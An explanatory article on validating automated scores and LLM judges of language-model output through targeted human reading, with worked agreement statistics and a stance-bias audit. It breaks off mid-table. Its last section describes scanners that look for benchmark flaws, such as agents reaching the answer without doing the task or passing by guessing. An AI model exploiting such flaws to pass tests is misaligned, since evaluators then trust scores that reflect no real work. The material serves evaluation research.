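# Checking automated scores of language-model text by having people read selected cases

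## What an automated score reports and what a reader can add

Researchers mostly grade language models' writing with automated scores, which are numbers or labels that a program or another model assigns without a person reading the text. Targeted case review tests such a score. A reviewer picks cases that could show what the score responds to, reads them closely, and compares the score with what they took from the text. This is slow and covers few texts, but it can reveal a fault that more scoring never would, which is that the score consistently and correctly measures one property while people use it to measure another.

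In a constructed example, two employees each ask a chatbot why colleagues keep interrupting them in meetings. The first is told, "That sounds frustrating. Some teams fall into the habit of talking over certain people, and your colleagues may not notice that they do it." The second is told, "That sounds frustrating. Your colleagues may find it hard to tell when you have finished, so try making your points shorter." Both answers open with the same sympathy and neither is harsh, so a tone score that rates politeness from 1 to 5 would plausibly give each of them a 5. An auditor who looks for unequal treatment by subtracting one score from the other would then get zero, even though only the second answer suggests that the employee should change.

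A reader notices that the first answer blames the colleagues, while the second blames the person who complained and also gives that person tasks to do. The politeness score is still correct, because the two answers are equally polite. But the zero difference does not show that the chatbot treated the two employees alike, because the score measures tone and the auditor was asking about blame.

Real model output can differ in the same way. In *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, Han (2026) asked a model why people might judge a woman in a workplace conflict to lack emotional control, then asked the same about a man. Neither answer was rude, but they explained the judgment differently. The answer about the woman was that observers hold stereotypes about emotional women and misread a normal reaction. The answer about the man was that he shows strong anger and so seems unable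 to regulate himself.

### Kinds of automated score

BLEU and ROUGE, the oldest scores still in wide use, measure how much wording a candidate text shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan". The candidate "The committee approved the plan" matches four of its five words, and "Members voted the proposal down" matches one, although only the second candidate has the right meaning. The actual formulas also count runs of several words, but this does not solve the problem. Later metrics partly solve it. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can earn credit, while COMET and BLEURT are models trained on human ratings. According to *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), correlation with human judgment ranges from about 0.4 for word-overlap metrics on summaries to above 0.9 for trained metrics on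 translation between languages with plenty of data.

A trained classifier needs no reference text. It takes a text, sometimes with a source document, and returns a label, usually with a probability, such as a 3 percent chance that a comment is toxic. The classifier learned that label from examples that people had annotated, so its working definition of toxicity is whatever those annotators applied. A user who has not read the annotators' instructions does not know exactly what the probability means.

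Evaluators can score code by running it. A test suite feeds inputs to a program, compares the outputs with the expected ones and returns a pass or a fail for each test. The score measures the program's behaviour on those inputs, which is more clearly defined than what any other kind of score measures. A pass doesn't show how the program behaves on untested inputs or whether a colleague could maintain the code.

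An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade text. The prompt contains the text, grading instructions and sometimes other material, such as the user's question, a reference answer or a second answer for comparison. The judge returns a number, a label or a preference, often with a written reason. Some prompts are a single line asking how fair an answer is, while others include a rubric, which lists features and rules for scoring each one. According to Han, what counts as unfair under a broad prompt depends on the judge model, whereas a rubric narrows that freedom but fixes in advance which features can affect the score. A rubric that lists courtesy and clarity but not blame would miss the difference between the two chatbot answers, as the politeness score did. The prompt, rubric, scale and unit of scoring together make up a readout, and two readouts meant to measure the same quality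 can give different results.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95 percent of the papers used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1 percent before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025, when 43 percent used human evaluation. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked their judge against people. Two annotators also went through 50 papers by hand and found that only 21 to 36 percent of the mentions of a metric stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure. The annotators' agreement was only moderate, so the range is rough, but even the upper figure is well below half.

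### Counting cases and reading them

One way to check a score is a large annotation study, in which researchers draw a random sample, have several annotators label every item under the same instructions, and estimate how often something occurs. If annotators find blame-shifting in 60 of 400 randomly drawn answers, the estimate is 15 percent, give or take about 3.5 points. The same labels can show how closely a score tracks the annotators' judgments. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison for 11 language models, using 20 existing datasets with human judgments on more than 70,000 items.

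Reviewers use a targeted case review to find out what the score is measuring. They pick cases that can help show this, such as a pair of answers that looks lopsided although the scores are equal, or a pair on which two readouts disagree. Because the cases are selected this way, the proportion with a fault indicates very little about the rate among all answers. If 12 of 20 chosen cases (60 percent) have a fault, the rate among all answers could still be 1 percent. Han, who reports on twenty reviewed cases, rules out using them to estimate prevalence.

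Reading a few cases can still settle a question that an annotation study doesn't test. If annotators labelled 400 answers like the two above for politeness, they would agree with one another and with the politeness score. The study would report an excellent match, but its data would not record the blame in the answers.

In a May 2026 paper, Han sorts reviewed cases into three groups. In an anchor case, independent readers see the same thing with similar strength. In a boundary disagreement, careful readers differ about whether, or how strongly, the property is present. In a score-object mismatch, the score summarizes something other than what readers use to interpret the text. This grouping comes from that one paper and is not yet standard vocabulary. Much of the older literature discusses score-object mismatches under the heading of construct validity. "Construct" is the usual word in psychology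 for the property a test is supposed to measure.

Mismatches also occur outside questions of blame and tone. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) covers teams of language-model agents. The study was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but its judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake was counted as hallucinating. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring rule, which suggests that a better judge model would not have helped. The error was also more harmful than random error would have been, because it was correlated with the treatment under study and so biased the comparison the study was designed to make.

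### Measures of agreement and error

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because some agreement comes from luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), work through an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and both choose "request" for 50, so they agree on 70 percent. But one of them used "statement" 30 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Had each handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have matched on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the items. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the two people achieved:

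κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be near or below zero despite high agreement when nearly everything falls into one category. If two people each use one label 95 percent of the time, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they reached 97 percent agreement but a kappa of only 0.027 (Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's but allows more than two raters). Both figures are correct, but when almost every rating is the same, the data provide very little evidence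 about whether raters can tell the categories apart. Anyone studying a rare property should expect this and report both numbers.

Cohen's kappa also counts every disagreement as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha lets the analyst say how far apart two labels are, works with any number of raters and copes with missing ratings. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

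Another of Artstein and Poesio's examples adds a third label, "check", which lies halfway between a statement and a request. Two people label 100 utterances and agree on 88. On six, one person chooses statement and the other request, which are a distance of 1 apart. On another six, they choose request and check, which are 0.5 apart. The observed disagreement is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.09. Random pairing of all the labels would give about 0.488, so alpha is 1 − 0.09 / 0.488, or about 0.82. Many social scientists rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, and different distances would give a different alpha for the same labels.

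For graded scores, analysts often check only whether two raters put the texts in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. If a reader gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1 although no two scores match. Swapping the judge's top two scores lowers it to 0.8. Bavaresco and colleagues used kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation for grades. GPT-4o, among the strongest models they tested, averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.50. Its results varied widely between datasets. Its kappa was 0.84 on one set of instruction-following answers and −0.24 on one set of conversations that people had rated for safety, where the models' own guardrails interfered. The models and these averages are now old. The more useful finding is that agreement depends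 on the property being judged, so a good result for one property is weak evidence about another.

Sensitivity and specificity apply when an analyst treats one side of the comparison as the truth. Suppose readers find blame-shifting in 10 of 100 answers. A score flags 8 of those 10, so its sensitivity is 0.8, and leaves 81 of the other 90 unflagged, so its specificity is 0.9. In total it flags 17 answers, 8 rightly and 9 wrongly. Reporting the raw rate would therefore give 17 percent instead of the readers' 10 percent, even though both measures look respectable.

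Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is 0.07 / 0.7, which recovers the 10 percent. In practice the analyst has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from items that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Without the correction, the distortion can be large. Lee and colleagues take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for correct answers. Its raw score overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75 percent and understates it when the true figure is above. By their formula, a real gap of ten percentage points between two models shrinks to six in the raw scores. The correction assumes that people have settled their disagreements and that their labels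 are right. If the labels concern politeness and the question concerns blame, the formula will still estimate politeness.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it stays the same when irrelevant conditions change. It is valid for a particular use if it measures what that use requires. The politeness score in the opening example may be reliable, and it is a valid measure of politeness, but it is not a valid measure of even-handedness.

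Reliability is easier to test, and most checks of LLM judges have tested it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that is only reliable to a thermometer welded to one reading, which nothing irrelevant can disturb. The experiment used two sorts of edit to scientific claims. Some changed only the formatting, register or clause order. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for instance by widening the population or deleting a "may". Three human annotators labelled every edit, and the researchers kept those whose intended effect a majority confirmed. They then set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. On average, the seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that overstated the evidence. When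 the edit deleted a hedge, they changed it 21 percent of the time.

The seven judges included several small, cheap models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56 percent of the meaningful edits. A stronger judge might do much better, but how much better would have to be tested on meaningful edits. A consistency check can't settle it, because Chen and colleagues prove that a judge with any given rate of steadiness on harmless edits can have any rate of response to meaningful ones.

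Checking reliability first still makes sense, because a judge whose ratings change with the wording of its prompt cannot track anything well. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a judge with people only after the judge has passed tests of consistency. But a reliability figure can reveal little about the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for a judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts, so the coefficient depended far more on the set of answers than on the judge.

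Human readers are open to the same doubt. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of an event who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong. A second reader who works without seeing the first reader's conclusions protects a review against one person's quirks, but not against an assumption both readers share.

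## Stating what the score is supposed to measure

The auditor in the opening example had a valid politeness score and a question about blame, and had never written down that these were different things. A case review therefore starts before anyone reads a case, with a short statement of four things: the object of the score, the unit it applies to, what in the text counts as evidence, and what lies outside it. For the two answers about interruptions, the statement could be this:

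- Object: whom the answer holds responsible for the interruptions, and whom it asks to change.
- Unit: the pair of answers, since one answer alone cannot be unequal.
- Evidence: the causes that the answer names and the person who receives its advice.
- Outside: politeness, sympathy, length, and whether anyone deserves the blame.

The reviewer should write down what the score is supposed to measure before reading any cases. A definition written afterward tends to fit the most striking cases, so those cases can no longer count against it.

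A study's result can depend on what its score is supposed to measure. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Carson Rodrigues scored one set of saved outputs in two ways, using the same labels from three LLM judges. When the score counted every mention of a wrong value, showing agents all their teammates' messages raised the error rate by 0.20. When it counted only values that an output asserted as its own, the change was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Nobody has yet checked the labels against human ones, but Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that broadcasting messages spreads errors from agent to agent.

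The unit being scored is easy to get wrong because most judges grade one text at a time. A judge that reads 100 cover letters separately can give each one full marks for originality even if all 100 open with the same sentence. Separate scores are sometimes enough. As Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, an evaluator can find the total amount of demeaning text in a set of outputs by counting it in each output and adding the counts. But adding separate scores can't measure repetition across a set or inequality between two answers, because both depend on how the texts compare with each other.

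As evidence, Wallach and colleagues ask for patterns that an observer could point to. In their example, an output demeans a group if it equates the group with an animal, an object or a disease. Listing the patterns lets people who know nothing about language models object to the list. They might notice that it leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

What a score should ignore depends on what it is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that rewriting a claim in a different register should not change a score for how well the claim fits its evidence, but should change a score for tone. Listing what the score should ignore also gives the reviewer something to test. In the same paper, simple predictors given only surface features of the answers reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons.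 A judge could match many of those votes by responding to form alone, so a reviewer who has listed length as an exclusion should check how well length predicts the score.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when testing traits that nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued that researchers need construct validation whenever no outside criterion fully defines the quality they want to measure. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others could argue that it measures something else, such as academic ambition. Researchers then need other evidence to decide between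 the two explanations. For example, ambition would be a less likely explanation if the scores were unrelated to social class and career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl also considered two tests that should measure the same construct but correlate less than expected. The fault may lie in either test or in how the researchers formulated the construct, and they cannot tell which from the correlation. The same problem arises when two readouts that should measure the same property correlate less than expected.

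Agreement between tests can also mislead, because tests that share a method can agree even when they measure different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. They reprinted data from the 1930s in which classmates rated schoolchildren for courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. Campbell and Fiske therefore called agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different methods validity, with a continuum between them. Agreement between two LLM judges with slightly different prompts is close to the reliability end.

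Evaluators of language models often don't state what a score is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 percent defined what they measured, but nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmarks came with evidence that they measured their target. The resulting checklist includes giving a precise definition, listing excluded aspects and measuring each component separately. When there is no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest saying what the thing is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

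*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller template, called a "concept spec". It uses sentence patterns with slots, such as one for a text that mentions a target group and conveys hate toward it. It also defines the key terms, lists what can fill each slot, and gives criteria or examples for what belongs. When the researchers put two published definitions into this form, an expert on hateful content gave one of them 1 out of 5 for clarity, and an expert on relationships between people and AI gave the other, on digital empathy, a 2. These are only two opinions, one per concept, but a reviewer should expect a first draft to need work. Giving the draft to a colleague with three or four trial texts is a quick way to find the gaps.

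Stating in a judge's rubric what to measure does not guarantee that the judge will measure it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with written grading criteria. The researchers kept each answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so a judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so in 16.8 percent of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent of pairs with answers from LLaMA. Some of the failures may come from bad reversals, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand without giving an error rate. Even with a generous allowance for bad reversals, many verdicts did not depend on the criterion.

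### An audit of who gets blamed and who gets excused

Han studies the stance of a model's explanation of a social conflict, meaning which side it excuses, which it blames, and whose complaint it takes seriously. No ready-made score exists for this. Han looks for stance in four places: where the text puts the causes, whom it holds answerable, who gets the benefit of the doubt, and whether it presents a complaint as reasonable. Stance does not include a judgment of bias, since one side may get more context because its situation requires more. Han therefore asks first what the difference is and only later whether anything justifies it.

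The main test set has 32 families of prompts from eight areas, including hiring, promotion, parenting leave and security screening. Each family has nine prompts about one situation with two sides, so a full run of one model gives 288 prompt-answer pairs. Eight of the prompts belong to three views of the situation, and the ninth is a question about the general principle.

In the surface view, both prompts describe an employee who is repeatedly interrupted in meetings, and they differ only in a group label, Black or White. The structural view replaces the labels with descriptions of two roles. A person in the first role starts with weaker authority, can have their right to speak challenged, and can lose credibility when interrupted. Colleagues more often treat a person in the second role as an ordinary authority. The conditional view restores the labels and adds evidence of either weak or normal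 authority. Each employee appears once under each condition, which makes four prompts.

The views are meant to separate possible causes of a difference. If the model explains the two surface prompts differently, the cause must be the label or chance variation in the model's answers, since nothing else changed. If the difference persists without labels, the model may be reasoning about the roles. If the difference follows the stated evidence whichever label is present, the model is probably using the evidence.

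However, the meaning of a difference depends on the view. The structural prompts describe two unlike situations, and a model that takes account of their details should explain them differently, so a high structural score may show only that the model followed the prompt. This fits Han's aim of measuring any difference in stance, but an auditor looking for unjustified differences could not use the structural score directly. The role descriptions are also not established facts about society. Han generated the underlying list of disadvantages with AI assistance and linked each entry to at least one source, but did not independently check every resulting description.

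### Three readouts of the same answers

Han scored the answers of one model, gpt-5.1, in three ways. The first is an older single-number score, kept for continuity. The second is a judge with a rubric of features, including who has agency in the explanation, how the explanation frames the situation and whether it stays faithful to the prompt. The third is a judge that compares the two answers in a pair directly. A higher number means a larger difference in stance between the two sides, averaged within each view.

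| Readout | Surface (group labels) | Structural (roles) | Conditional (stated evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older single score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Feature rubric | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| Direct comparison of the pair | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

All three rows cover the same answers, but each readout ranks a different influence first. An auditor with only the older score would conclude that gpt-5.1 responds mainly to group labels. With the feature rubric, stated evidence would appear to matter most, closely followed by roles, and labels least. With the direct comparison, roles would appear to matter most.

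The order of the numbers within a row is safer to interpret than their size across rows, because one point on one readout may not equal one point on another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. For instance, judges over-rated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they treated zero as neutral.

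Their experiment also suggests that the choice of readout matters most when people agree less about what is being scored. They tested 120 judge designs on the sentiment of sentences and 120 on toxicity, and compared them with human ratings. Only one design was off by more than 0.2 points on average for sentiment, on which people agreed well (an alpha of 0.86), but about a third were for toxicity, where alpha was 0.68. Stance in an explanation is probably harder to judge than either, so large differences between readouts are not surprising.

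The biggest shift in Han's study came from a second test set of 20 families on contested topics, such as scholarships for one racial group. In a rerun labelled "clean8", a label that suggests eight families, gpt-5.1's answers had a mean surface score of 1.25 under the feature rubric and 0.0 under the direct comparison. For gpt-5-mini, a smaller model, the scores were 1.125 and 0.0.

Han takes this as a sign that a conservative judge can suppress real contrasts. That may well be right, but it assumes that the feature rubric was correct. In some of the contested pairs, the first question is why people might defend a policy and the second is why others might call it unfair. These questions need different answers, so a judge that allows for this could reasonably return zero. Cronbach and Meehl's three possibilities are all still possible, and choosing among them requires reading the answers.

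Under Wallach and colleagues' approach, if two instruments implement the same explicit definition, a disagreement between them points to a fault in the implementation. If their definitions differ, the disagreement may come from the definitions, the implementations or both. Han describes the three readouts as attempts at the same object at different levels of abstraction, which puts them in the second, harder case. Han also piloted a fourth readout, which scored single answers, but left it out as too flat. The readout may have been weak enough to justify that decision, but dropping a readout because it shows little difference biases the remaining set toward those that show more.

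### Could the shifts be noise?

Han reports no confidence intervals and no repeated runs of the judges, although LLM judges do give different verdicts when rerun. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 comparisons 50 times each with two older OpenAI models, shuffling the order of the answers. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a comparison differed from the majority verdict. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so this is close to a worst case. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports three runs of three judges on MT-Bench, in which even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

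Averages are steadier than single verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95 percent intervals for the judge's mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, a small fraction of the spread between the models under test. Han's means are based on far fewer items, so they are steadier than single verdicts but less steady than the means in *MÖVE*.

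Suppose a rerun would change each family's score with a standard deviation of one point, which is large for scores that mostly average below 1. The mean over 32 families would then have a standard error of 1/√32, or about 0.18, and the difference between two such means would have a standard error of about 0.25. The surface scores of the older readout and the feature rubric differ by 0.28, so noise of this size could easily explain the gap.

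The reversal between the two readouts is harder to attribute to noise. The surface view is 0.41 above the structural view on the older score and 0.28 below it on the feature rubric, a swing of 0.69. The swing is calculated from four means, so its standard error would be about 0.35, or about half the swing. If the noise per family were half a point, the swing would be almost four standard errors.

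One of Han's own checks suggests that the noise was small. Han rewrote the structural prompts for eight families as direct "why" questions and ran them again with both models. Although the prompts and answers were new, 13 of the 16 structural scores did not change. The exceptions were two families for gpt-5.1 and one for gpt-5-mini. The check is weaker than it looks, because some of the eight families were controls with little difference to detect, and a score that is always zero cannot reveal noise. It still makes noise of a full point per family unlikely. Noise is an even less likely explanation for the fall to exactly 0.0 on contested topics, because it would have left scattered scores above zero.

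Wording is a more serious worry. Yagubyan also gave the judges a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25 percent of cases, though the test used only ten questions. Part of the difference between Han's readouts could likewise come from phrasing rather than from which features each one scores. Han could test this with little extra work by running the feature rubric in two paraphrases. If the order of the three views changed as much between paraphrases as it does between readouts, the table would provide little information about stance.

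### The families with an overstated difference

Han's main result is that the surface view alone overstated the difference in 12 of the 32 families for gpt-5.1 and in 11 for gpt-5-mini. A script put a family in this group if its surface score was at least 2 and its pattern across the views included a contraction in the structural view. The remaining 20 and 21 families counted as stable.

The script took the scores as given, so any doubt about them also applies to the count. The count also seems to depend on the older score. Twelve families with a surface score of at least 2 contribute at least 24 points, so the mean over all 32 families must be at least 0.75 unless scores can be negative. The feature rubric's mean for gpt-5.1 was 0.656, so under that condition it cannot have produced the count, although Han presents it as the main judge. The older score could have, since its mean was 0.938.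 It also shows the largest surface differences and the smallest structural ones, so it is the most likely to show a contraction.

If the count does come from the older score, most of the 20 "stable" families would be ones in which the surface view showed little difference in the first place. A mean of 0.938 over 32 families is about 30 points in total. At least 24 of those points belong to the overstated group, which leaves at most 6 for the 20 stable families, an average of no more than 0.3. Han's definition counts families with a low signal as stable, so the count of 20 doesn't show 20 lasting differences in how the model assigns blame.

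Selection is also a problem, because the script looks for a drop among families it picked for their high surface scores, and some of those scores will have been high by luck. If 24 families each had a true difference of 1, and a judge returned 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, about eight would score 2. If the judge scored those eight again with the same prompts, five or six would come out lower. Real scores are surely less noisy than this, and some of Han's contractions are probably genuine. Nobody can know how many without a second surface run, which would show how often a high score falls when nothing has changed.

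So the 12 and the 11 work better as a list of families to read than as an estimate of how often surface comparisons mislead.

### Running two readouts before reading

Despite these doubts, a reviewer can still use the readouts to find cases, because neither readout has to be right for that purpose. When two scores disagree, either at least one omits or mismeasures something the other reflects, or one is noisy. Reading the text is the quickest way to find out which.

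Automated scoring also takes less of the reviewers' time. Each of Han's 32 families has one surface pair, one structural pair and two conditional pairs of answers, which makes 128 pairs in total. Scoring every pair with two readouts produces 256 scores, which a program can collect unattended. Two people would need days to read all 128 pairs closely.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, 60 judge designs marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90 percent agreed on another 124. The researchers resolved the remaining 47, less than 8 percent of the set, by hand.

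For the other 553 answers, they accepted the majority verdict as the truth. This is a weakness because any mistake that nearly all the designs shared would have counted as correct. In the opening example, two politeness rubrics would agree perfectly on both chatbot answers, so comparing their scores would not flag the pair for a reader. Campbell and Fiske's argument for unlike methods applies here too. A second readout should differ from the first in more than phrasing, for example by scoring both answers together if the first scores them separately. The reviewer will still need another way to find the cases where every readout makes the same mistake.

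Readouts have to be compared case by case. If one readout gives two pairs scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2, both have a mean of 1 even though they disagree on both pairs. A table of means like Han's can therefore show that readouts differ, but not on which pairs, and similar means would not have shown that they agree.

Running each readout several times on the pairs where the two disagree most, before anyone reads them, helps show whether the disagreement is noise. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability. If the disagreement disappears under repetition, it was noise, and the reviewer can return the pair to the pool. If it persists, the reviewer can read the text with a specific question in mind. For example, when the feature rubric shows a large difference and the direct comparison shows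 none, the reviewer can ask whether the two prompts already account for everything that differs between the answers.

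## Choosing which cases to read

Reading only the cases where two readouts disagree cannot reveal a mistake that both make. A reviewer with time for 50 cases therefore has to include other kinds of cases too, and the selection limits what the reading can show.

Political scientists have a similar problem when they pick a few countries to study in depth. Picking so few at random can fail, as Seawright and Gerring (2008) showed with a simulation in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. They drew random samples from a population with values between 0 and 1 and a mean of 0.5. The sample means had a standard deviation of about 0.009 across 500 samples of 1,000 cases, but 0.128 across 500 samples of five cases. With five cases, one researcher could easily get a mean of 0.37 and another a mean of 0.63.

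Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing cases by how they compare with all the others. Their running example is the relation between wealth and democracy in 1995. A typical case is a country about as democratic as its wealth predicts. An extreme case has an unusual value on a single measure, such as Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which had the lowest possible democracy rating. A deviant case is far from the prediction, such as Singapore, which was much less democratic than its wealth predicted. A case is deviant only relative to a theory, and it stops being deviant once a better theory explains it.

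With an automated score, the theory is that the score tracks the property readers care about.

### What each kind of case can show

Some cases are typical examples that the reviewer expects to be clear, such as an openly insulting answer with a politeness score of 1. If readers find the answer polite, something basic is wrong, such as a reversed scale or confusing instructions. If they agree with the score, the reviewer learns little about harder texts. The score may even be right for the wrong reason, for example because it depends on length and insulting answers tend to be short.

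Low-difference controls are cases in which the reviewer expects to find no difference, such as two answers to the same prompt. They show how often the score or the readers report one anyway. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested an LLM judge that saw only an agent's final reply to a customer. Some of the faults the researchers inserted left this reply unchanged, so the judge had nothing to detect. It still flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds. Without those controls, the judge would have seemed to detect some of the faults.

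Cases on which readouts disagree are deviant cases. The disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong, even when one side is human. *ConflictScore* (2026) introduces a metric for conflicting evidence, and its human validation covered 50 randomly chosen cases in which the metric differed from the reference label. In 28 of them the reference label was wrong or noisy. (Choosing cases because readers disagreed about them adds a bias of its own.)

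Reading texts with extreme scores is useful when the reviewer has no particular suspicion yet. The ten highest-scoring texts often share a feature, and that feature may be causing the high scores. Seawright and Gerring warn against treating extreme cases as representative, but they see no harm in reading them as long as the researcher also considers the rest of the population.

A confident score is also a poor reason to skip a case. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that moved human labels away from groups of answers with confident scores. For one question-answering system, the scores in the top group were almost 1, yet people judged that the cited evidence supported only 77 percent of its answers. The rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, and the mean squared error of the system's estimated quality rose by 71.7 percent.

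Reading cases that score near a threshold shows whether the cut-off is in the right place. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used this method to check a program that flags people who appear in both the training and the test data of a face-recognition system. The researchers examined ten flags from each of six score bands, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the cut-off, where they expected the most false alarms. With text, careful readers are also most likely to disagree about how strongly a text shows the property when its score is near the threshold. That disagreement can hide a disagreement about what is being measured, so these cases are a poor test of whether the score measures the right property.

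Only cases that the score did not flag can reveal what it misses. Han gives a companion to the example about emotional control. When the two people were a Black and a White person instead of a woman and a man, the surface answers looked balanced, and a difference appeared only after the prompts described roles instead of groups. A reviewer who read only pairs with high surface scores would have skipped this pair.

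A random sample is the simplest basis for estimating how common a fault is, and it can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. It works less well for rare faults, since 50 random cases will contain only one or two examples, on average, of a fault that occurs in 3 percent of cases. But purposive selection is not always better. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compares nine methods in simulations, and the three that generally did best were simple random sampling, diverse selection (cases that cover the full range of values), and influential selection (cases that could change the overall result).

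Influential and diverse cases both suit text scores. An influential case would change a study's conclusion if someone rescored it, so it is worth reading when the conclusion depends on a few dozen scores. Seawright and Gerring note that single cases rarely matter this much in samples above about 1,000. For diverse cases, they suggest dividing the population into categories and drawing at random within each. The two papers are about estimating causes in social science, so neither ranks methods for checking a score. But random draws within groups give a reviewer much of what they need, and most of the larger studies below use them.

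### Scanning transcripts for benchmark flaws

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used flagged and unflagged cases to test a set of LLM judges. The judges, which the researchers call scanners, read transcripts of AI agents at work on benchmark tasks. They looked for four flaws in the benchmarks themselves:

- Access to the answer: the agent could find the solution without doing the task.
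- Tool failure: broken software or a missing resource made the agent fail.
- Guessing vulnerability: an agent could pass by guessing.
- Ambiguous answer format: the task did not explain how to write the answer, so a correct solution could fail.

Scanners and people graded each transcript from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evidence of the flaw, 1 meant a potential flaw, 2 meant a clear flaw, and 3 meant a clear flaw that changed whether agents passed. The researchers counted a 2 or 3 as a flag. They developed the scanner prompts on one set of transcripts, which included some with artificial flaws because natural flaws were scarce. They then froze the prompts and ran them on a separate test set with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

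For human reading, they aimed to select 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark in the test set. A simple random sample would have contained few flaws, giving readers few chances to check whether a scanner caught them.

The table gives each scanner's F1 score, which is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), where precision is the share of flags that readers confirm. Accuracy would be misleading because a scanner that never flags anything is right about every sound transcript. The GPT-5.4 scanner for tool failure had an accuracy of 0.88, but readers confirmed only about 16 percent of its flags.

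| Flaw | Transcripts scanned | Transcripts read | Flaws readers confirmed | F1, GPT-5.4 | F1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing vulnerability | 256 | 79 | 19 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
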